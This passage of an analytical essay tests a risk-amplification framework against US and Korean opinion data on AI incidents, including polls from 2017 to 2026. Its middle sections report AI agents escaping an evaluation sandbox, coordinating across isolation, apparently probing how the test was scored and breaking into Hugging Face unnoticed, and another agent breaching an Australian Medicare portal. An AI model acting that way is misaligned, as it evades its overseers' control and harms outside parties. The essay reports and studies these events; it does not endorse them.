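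AAA, the American motoring association, has repeatedly asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. In late 2017, 63% said they would. The figure rose to 73% in April 2018, a month after the crash, and was still 71% in January 2019. The crash may not explain all of the ten-point rise, because the figure had fallen by 15 points during 2017, a year with no such death. Even after the crash, it remained below the 78% recorded in early 2017. A Tesla driver also died in March 2018 while using the car's driver-assistance system, so the April survey measured the effect of at least two accidents.

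### Young users of Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots playing fictional characters. In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida sued the company, alleging that his attachment to one of its chatbots had contributed to his suicide. Other families sued in 2025, one of them over the death of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. The company agreed to settle several of the cases in January 2026, so no jury decided how far the chatbots were to blame.

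These deaths had nearly every feature the amplification framework associates with a strong reaction: young victims, grieving parents who spoke to reporters, a company to blame and a danger that most parents had never considered. Parents could control this danger by taking away a phone, but only if they knew about the conversations. Each new lawsuit brought more news coverage.

Officials responded to companion chatbots as a whole category. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they kept children safe from these chatbots, and California passed a law on them the next month. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations that November. Futurism reported Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026.

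General worry about AI, however, did not change. Pew Research Center (2026) reports whether people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both about the increased use of AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
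| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The Florida lawsuit came between the surveys of August 2024 and June 2025, when the share of people who were concerned went from 51% to 50%. Most of the later lawsuits, the federal inquiry and the ban on teenagers came between the last two surveys, when the share rose by two points. A question about AI in daily life may be too broad to register fear of one product. A parent could decide to keep their child away from companion chatbots and still give Pew the same answer as before.

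The only large change in Pew's series came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. The question's wording differed slightly in 2021 but was the same in these two surveys. During those months, millions of people first tried ChatGPT, and AI researchers published open letters calling for a pause and warning of extinction. No single accident dominated the period. A new technology and public warnings thus seem able to change general opinion without a disaster, though nobody can tell from Pew's figures which of the two caused the rise.

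### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills got out of the test and broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that neither company knew about the break-in at first.

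The countable harm was an intrusion and the cost of dealing with it, with no reported deaths or injuries. But the incident had very high signal value, because hundreds of agents cooperated against their developer's intentions and nobody noticed. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot", which is close to what signal value means.

News about the attack continued for months. In mid-September, two months after it happened, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked to a new story reporting that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses long before the main attack. On November 16, California sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

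### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

By September the public already knew about the Hugging Face case, so an agent breaking into somebody's computers was no longer new. The Australian case added a government target, health records and a delay of about three months. The prime minister's two remarks fit the framework's claim that reactions depend on the conduct of those in charge as well as on the damage. His government began planning tighter rules for AI. There seem to be no Australian polls that used the same question before and after the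 disclosure, and American polls are a poor substitute.

### The polls of autumn 2026

In September the warnings became much more prominent. A researcher left Anthropic, saying that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman, but President Trump dismissed the fears.

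Pollsters responded quickly with five polls. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* appeared on September 18, and Ipsos finished a four-day online poll of 1,277 adults for Reuters on September 20. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on September 30. On October 8, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported the results of the fifth poll, by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago.

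| Poll | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | How great is the risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Politico | Should development pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of its benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS News | Will AI models act on their own to harm people? | most people worry that they will |
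| Reuters | Is AI having a positive or negative impact on society? | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Reuters | Would slower AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Will AI do more harm or more good in your day-to-day life? | 53% harm, 34% good |
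| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |

The question about human survival is in the pollster's exact words, as quoted in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026). The other questions are paraphrases.

These figures show that the public was worried, but not that it had become more worried. The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival made headlines, but there is no earlier result for that question, so nobody can tell whether the share was lower in June. The question also asks about a threat that AI "could potentially" pose, so people could express concern even if they thought the threat unlikely.

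Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. Roser counts only surveys that recruit people at random, because panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, while Pew found 3% when it asked randomly recruited people. Politico's online poll found that 17% think AI is almost certain to destroy humanity, but careless respondents may have inflated the figure for such an extreme answer.

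### The same question before and after

Several pollsters did repeat a question, and the results are less dramatic. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025.

| Question | Earlier | Later | Change | What happened in between |
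|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 | +11 | no break-ins by agents yet |
| Quinnipiac: the same | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 | break-ins and warnings |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative impact on society | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 | mainly the warnings |

The second row is the most useful because it covers both the July break-in and the September warnings. Worry had been rising by about one percentage point a month and would have reached 61% by September at that pace, but it stayed level. With samples of roughly 1,400 people, sampling error could mask a true rise of about two points, but not a ten-point rise.

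Reuters described its 39% as the highest figure since the question began in March. The poll has a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

which is larger than the change. The rise could be real, but it could also be luck.

Other surveys also show that attitudes began to sour earlier. Gallup (2026), which interviewed people in May, reports that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% in April 2025 to 64% in March 2026, while the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%. Expected job losses may be part of the reason. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to lead to fewer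 jobs rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

In January, Fox News asked voters a question similar to AP-NORC's about the speed of AI. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, 33% at the right pace and 6% too slowly. AP-NORC's 64% is five points higher, but Fox reported results for voters and AP-NORC for all adults, and they worded the question differently, so the comparison can't support a strong conclusion.

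Fear of extinction may have changed differently from general opinion about AI. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share of people naming AI as a possible cause of human extinction rose by ten points after December 2025, more than chance would usually produce. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. It gives no figures between those dates, so the rise among liberals could have happened at any time in those three years. Still, the public may have decided that a danger it once thought remote was worth mentioning, without changing its view of AI in everyday life.

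The gap between liberals and conservatives is new. In the 2024 Pew data, politics barely predicted how worried people were. By September 2026, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In the framework's terms, one political group may be amplifying the signal while another attenuates it, with a president who plays down the danger as one of the stations. The gap opened before the incidents, though. Roser reports that in Pew's June 2026 survey, a month before the July break-in, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited.

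### Incident or warning?

Even if worry had clearly risen in September, it would be hard to tell whether the break-in or the warnings caused it. The executives and researchers were warning about the kind of behaviour that OpenAI's agents had just shown, and reporters retold the break-in whenever they covered the warnings. Quinnipiac introduced its results with the phrase "Following recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which covers both.

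Better timing would help only partly. Suppose the break-in alone would raise worry by two points and the warnings alone by one, but the two together raise it by eight, because people learn from the warnings what the break-in means and believe the warnings because of the break-in. A daily tracker would show a rise of two points in July and another six in September. An analyst would naturally credit the warnings with all six, but five of those points arose only because both events happened.

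The available monthly data do narrow things down a little. The break-in was public knowledge by August, so Reuters' August figure of 36% should already include some of its effect, and the three-point rise by September is a rough measure of what the warnings added. Reuters also found that 69% of people had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development. If the warnings affected only those people, their worry would have risen by

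3 / 0.69 ≈ 4.3 points

A modest effect like this fits experiments in which reading warnings usually changed opinions slightly. But the September reports about the break-in make the effect hard to isolate, and the margin of error adds further uncertainty.

Rutgers University also ran a survey between the two events. Its *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026 and that the share who felt angry had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Worry and anger were therefore already common before the executives spoke up. The survey can't show how much of either the break-in caused, because the previous survey was nearly two years old.

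The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) is best placed to do better, because it asked random samples the same core questions about AI in February–March and in June–July. The second round closed on July 19, before the warnings, so a third would let researchers compare the new figure with a trend from two earlier readings. Daily counts of news stories and internet searches could also show whether attention jumped when the break-in became public or only when famous people started talking about it, though a person who searches for "rogue AI" may be curious rather than afraid.

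The effect of warnings about AI may also depend on whether people trust those who give them. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned that the technology could kill humanity believed what they were saying, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. The warnings might have no effect on that 26%, or might even make AI companies look less honest to them.

### What Korean newspapers and their readers discussed

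The framework assumes that news coverage passes a signal on to the public. Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, examined this link in South Korea using 56,468 news articles about generative AI and 68,393 reader comments on them. The articles, from 115 outlets, appeared on Naver, the country's largest news portal, between January 2023 and June 2024. For each article, they collected up to ten comments, choosing those with the most likes after subtracting dislikes.

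Software sorted the news and comments into topics by meaning. The six largest news topics were all about business and technology, including corporate uses of AI, robots, the chipmakers Samsung and Hynix, and the stock market. The largest comment topic was the short selling of shares, which made up 8% of the comments analysed. Other comments dealt with smartphones, copyright, lost cryptocurrency and self-driving cars.

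To compare the two sides on risk, Kim and Jung took definitions of 22 risks from earlier research and measured how closely each topic's language resembled each definition. The software represents a text as a list of numbers, and the resemblance between lists *A* and *B* is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (length of *A* × length of *B*)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have nothing in common. Kim and Jung treat 0.5 as the lowest meaningful score.

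| Rank | News articles | Readers' comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cybersecurity (0.576) | Misuse (0.507) |
| 2 | Misuse (0.558) | Industry disruption (0.506) |
| 3 | Industry disruption (0.518) | Governance (0.492) |
| 4 | Governance (0.510) | Labour market (0.483) |
| 5 | Hallucination (0.508) | Leakage of sensitive data (0.482) |

Kim and Jung conclude that the press amplified AI's risks but had limited influence on readers, because the public had its own agenda. Their evidence supports the second claim better than the first. Readers commenting on AI articles often wrote about their share portfolios, which would be surprising if newspapers simply passed alarm on to them. But the six main news topics give little sign that the press amplified the risks.

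The contrast between the two rankings is also weaker than it looks. Three risks appear in both lists, and only two of the comment scores reach the researchers' threshold. A newspaper sentence may resemble an academic definition more than an angry comment does simply because newspapers and academic definitions both use formal prose. Above all, resemblance doesn't measure fear. "Hackers will never get past this system" and "hackers will ruin us" are both about cybersecurity, but only the second expresses fear. Kim and Jung acknowledge that they had no objective measure of how much either side amplified or attenuated a risk.

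The study also covers a period before the agent break-ins, and the articles it analyzes are about generative AI in general. It gives reason not to treat news volume as a measure of public worry, but it can't show how Koreans would have reacted to a dramatic incident.

### Did the worry spread, last or change behaviour?

Experiments on algorithmic transference suggest that one system's failure should make people think worse of AI in general. A large effect of this kind after July should have appeared in answers to questions about AI as a whole, but Quinnipiac's figures show no sign of one. People may instead have come to distrust the industry. In September, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% told Reuters that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Neither result is specific to one company, so it is unclear whether people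 blamed OpenAI alone or AI companies in general.

It is harder to say whether September's concern faded. In a mid-October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). The 57% can't be read as a rise from the 39% who saw a negative impact in Reuters' poll, because half of Reuters' respondents were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in the October poll took a side.

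The public has not stopped using AI. Worry and use were already rising together before the incidents. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up seven points in two years, and 48% used it at least monthly, up six points in six months. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) also found use increasing as views of AI became more negative.

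The same seems to hold after July. In Gallup's surveys of American employees, the share who used AI at work at least a few times a year rose from 45% in the third quarter of 2025 to 53% in the third quarter of 2026, and daily use rose from 10% to 16%. Some of them may have had no choice, since employers often decide which software their staff use. But in the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same share as in the whole population. People can evidently keep using a tool they find useful while worrying about where the technology is heading.

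### Verdicts on the six predictions

1. An unfamiliar failure of control draws more reaction than its damage suggests: supported for officials, untested for the public. Arizona suspended a company's tests after one death in a year when traffic killed thousands of pedestrians, and Australia planned new rules after a breach whose direct effects its prime minister called minor. The public's answers are less clear. In September, after two months of news about rogue agents, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm and only 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. This counts slightly against the prediction, but the second figure may have been lower still before July.

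2. People pay too little attention to diffuse harms: untested. A fair test would compare the coverage of, say, biased hiring software with that of a break-in, and divide each by the number of people harmed. Worry about jobs is a reason for doubt. Unemployment caused by AI would be spread over millions of people, with no single dramatic event, and yet 71% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Perhaps people overlook a diffuse harm only when they can't imagine it happening to them.

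3. Heavy coverage increases worry, even when it is balanced: contradicted for Americans' general opinion of AI in 2026. The share expecting more harm than good did not rise between March and September, despite the break-in and the warnings. The prediction does better with narrow fears. Fear of riding in a self-driving car rose after the Uber crash, and more people now mention AI as a possible cause of extinction, though neither result isolates the effect of coverage. No poll compared changes in worry among people who had heard the news and people who hadn't.

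4. Blame and distrust prolong attention: untested. The Medicare breach was still in the news in November, after a late disclosure, but so was the Hugging Face break-in. Two incidents that differ in their targets and size can't show what the delay contributed. Researchers would need many pairs of similar incidents and a count of the days each stayed in the news.

5. Reactions spread to unrelated systems: untested for the public, and supported only in part for officials and companies. Toyota paused its self-driving tests after Uber's crash, and the Federal Trade Commission questioned seven chatbot companies at once. In both cases the reaction spread to similar products, which falls short of what the prediction requires. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, which sounds like a reaction against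 the whole industry. But three-quarters already thought in March that the government was doing too little.

6. Later corrections repair the facts more than the worry: untested. AAA's figure was still high ten months after the Uber crash, but AAA did not ask what people believed about the accident, and no single report had corrected a false first impression. For the 2026 incidents, a pollster would have to ask what people think OpenAI's agents did, as well as how worried they are, and repeat both questions after a clear correction.
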